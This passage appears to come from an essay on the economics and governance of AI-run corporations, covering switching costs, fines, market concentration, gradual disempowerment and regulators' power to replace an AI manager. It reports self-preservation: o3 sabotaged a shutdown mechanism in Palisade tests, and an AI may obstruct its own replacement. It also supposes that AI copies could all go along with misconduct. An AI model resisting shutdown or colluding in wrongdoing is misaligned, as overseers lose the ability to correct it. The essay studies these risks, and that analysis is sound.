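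Some barriers would be harder to design away. To take on more customers, a logistics company needs warehouses and trucks, whereas a payments company can rent more computers. If an AI-run logistics operator moves 90% of a country's goods, and its only rival moves 10% and could handle a fifth more than it does now, the rival has room for only about 2.2% of the operator's business. The operator's other customers would have to wait for the rival to expand. A government could reduce the problem by owning the warehouses and letting companies compete to run them, so that a new operator could use the existing buildings.

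Rivals might also be too similar for switching to help. If two operators run on the same AI model, a customer who leaves one because of its misconduct may find the other doing the same thing. Hirschman described a similar problem in an industry where every firm's product has the same defect and unhappy customers just move from one firm to another. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to vary how they train their models, so that AIs don't all end up with the same goals.

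### Would competition between AI developers help?

If one developer's models were much better than everyone else's, customers would also have less choice among AI-run organizations. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought this fairly likely because they expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

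Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They reject the comparison between AI and railways, both of which cost a lot to build and little to use, and the idea that the company with the most users will collect the most data, build the best model and so attract still more users. They argue that AI companies now compete mainly to build better virtual environments where their models learn by practising. They also point out that the industry is highly innovative despite having only a few firms.

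If they are right, that helps with only part of the problem. The shops in the example need the operator because their customers use it, and they would still need it if a dozen companies made equally good models. Competition among developers makes it easier for someone to start a rival operator, but it doesn't bring the rival any users.

Goldstein and Salib also think some market power may be good for the AI industry, because the prospect of high profits encourages innovation. High profits encourage honesty too, but only if misconduct would put those profits at risk.

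### Would it lose more than it gained?

If the operator had to connect to its rivals, shops accounting for a twentieth of its profit might leave over the hidden delay. It would lose $4.5 billion of future profit, which is more than enough to deter it. Without the connection perhaps one in 200 would leave, costing it $450 million. It would then take a fine of about $2.8 billion, on top of repaying the shops, to make honesty pay. (The departure rates are guesses, but the gap between them matters more than their exact size.)

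A court could impose such a fine, since the operator's business is worth $90 billion. It's less clear who would bear the loss. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, so an owner could lose their whole investment but usually no more. They would let courts hold owners personally liable if, for example, an owner had left the A-corp with too little money to cover the harm it might do.

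A fine matters to the AIs in charge if it takes away resources they would have used. It could therefore deter them more directly than it deters the managers of a human-run firm, where shareholders pay for what the managers did. But an operator with captive customers will earn the money back. The $2.8 billion fine in the example is less than four months' profit, so the AIs might barely have to change their plans.

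### No managers to jail

Human-run firms that nobody can leave also escape reputational discipline, as Equifax and Raytheon largely did. An AI-run organization would be worse only if it lacked the other restraints on such firms.

One of those restraints is that managers can lose their careers or their freedom even when their firm loses nothing, and an AI has neither to lose. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an A-corp still wouldn't shield owners who ordered it to break the law. But owners who gave no such order and couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm might face no personal penalty beyond a fall in the value of their shares.

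The closest thing to dismissing an AI manager is replacing it with a different AI. This might be quicker than replacing a human board, as the new AI could take over the same accounts and records immediately. The threat of replacement would deter misconduct only in an AI that acts to avoid being replaced, and such an AI may also obstruct its replacement. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Palisade found that o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", so the result depends a lot on the details of the test.

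Employees restrain firms too, by refusing to do things or by telling outsiders, as the paralegal who copied the tobacco documents did. An AI-run operator might have few people who could notice that payments were clearing late. Its AIs could in principle also refuse to take part in misconduct or report it. But if they were all copies of one model, they might all go along with it, whereas among a thousand employees there is a fair chance that one will object.

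### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions can't function without people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. If AIs did most of the work, a strike would stop very little. Households would also have less to spend unless governments redistributed a great deal of money, so a boycott would cost a firm less.

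If most of an AI-run firm's customers were other AI-run firms, people could lose their influence over it even if they were free to leave. Suppose households provide 70% of the firm's profit and a tenth of them leave after a scandal. The firm loses 7% of its profit. If households provide only 10%, the same boycott costs it 1%.

Those AI-run customers might be better than people at punishing misconduct. They could check every payment, compare operators constantly and switch within hours if one delayed their money. They would have no such reason to leave an operator that cheated only households or polluted a river. The evidence from human-run firms is that customers seldom punish harm to outsiders. In an economy of AI-run firms, reputational discipline could therefore become stronger overall but protect people less.

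Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would make up for this. They point to states that rely on revenue from oil and other natural resources, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI-run companies might also become less responsive to its citizens. If it taxed the payments operator to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that itself depended on the operator.

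Nobody can yet test this argument about incentives on an economy in which AIs do most of the work. The comparison with oil states isn't decisive either. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country's existing institutions matter as well as its sources of revenue. But in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, each firm and government could adopt AI simply because it was cheaper or better than the alternative, without any AI rebelling or even breaking the law.

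### Powers that owners and states would keep

In response to the worry about disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues argue that people would still have the vote. Governments could ban AI-run organizations from critical sectors, tax A-corps and redistribute the money, or tie the size of an A-corp to its record of trustworthy behaviour. Under that last rule, an operator that cheated would lose legal permission to grow, even if the shops that relied on it couldn't leave.

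Such a rule would work best before the operator became indispensable. A regulator can easily refuse to let a company grow from 10% of payments to 20%, but cutting one from 90% to 80% means finding someone else to handle about $1 trillion of payments. Regulators facing that kind of decision tend to leave the company in place, as American reviewers did when they approved Microsoft's cloud because agencies already relied on it.

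A state could still punish the owners of an indispensable operator without interrupting its service, by taking some of their shares, much as happened at PG&E. To change the operator's behavior, the state might also have to replace the AIs in charge. Whoever holds a particular digital key controls an A-corp, so a court could order the owners to issue a new key to a different AI and cancel the old key. Payments would continue only if the new AI could run the system without the old AI's help. A regulator would need to test that in advance, with real payments, while the old AI was still cooperating.
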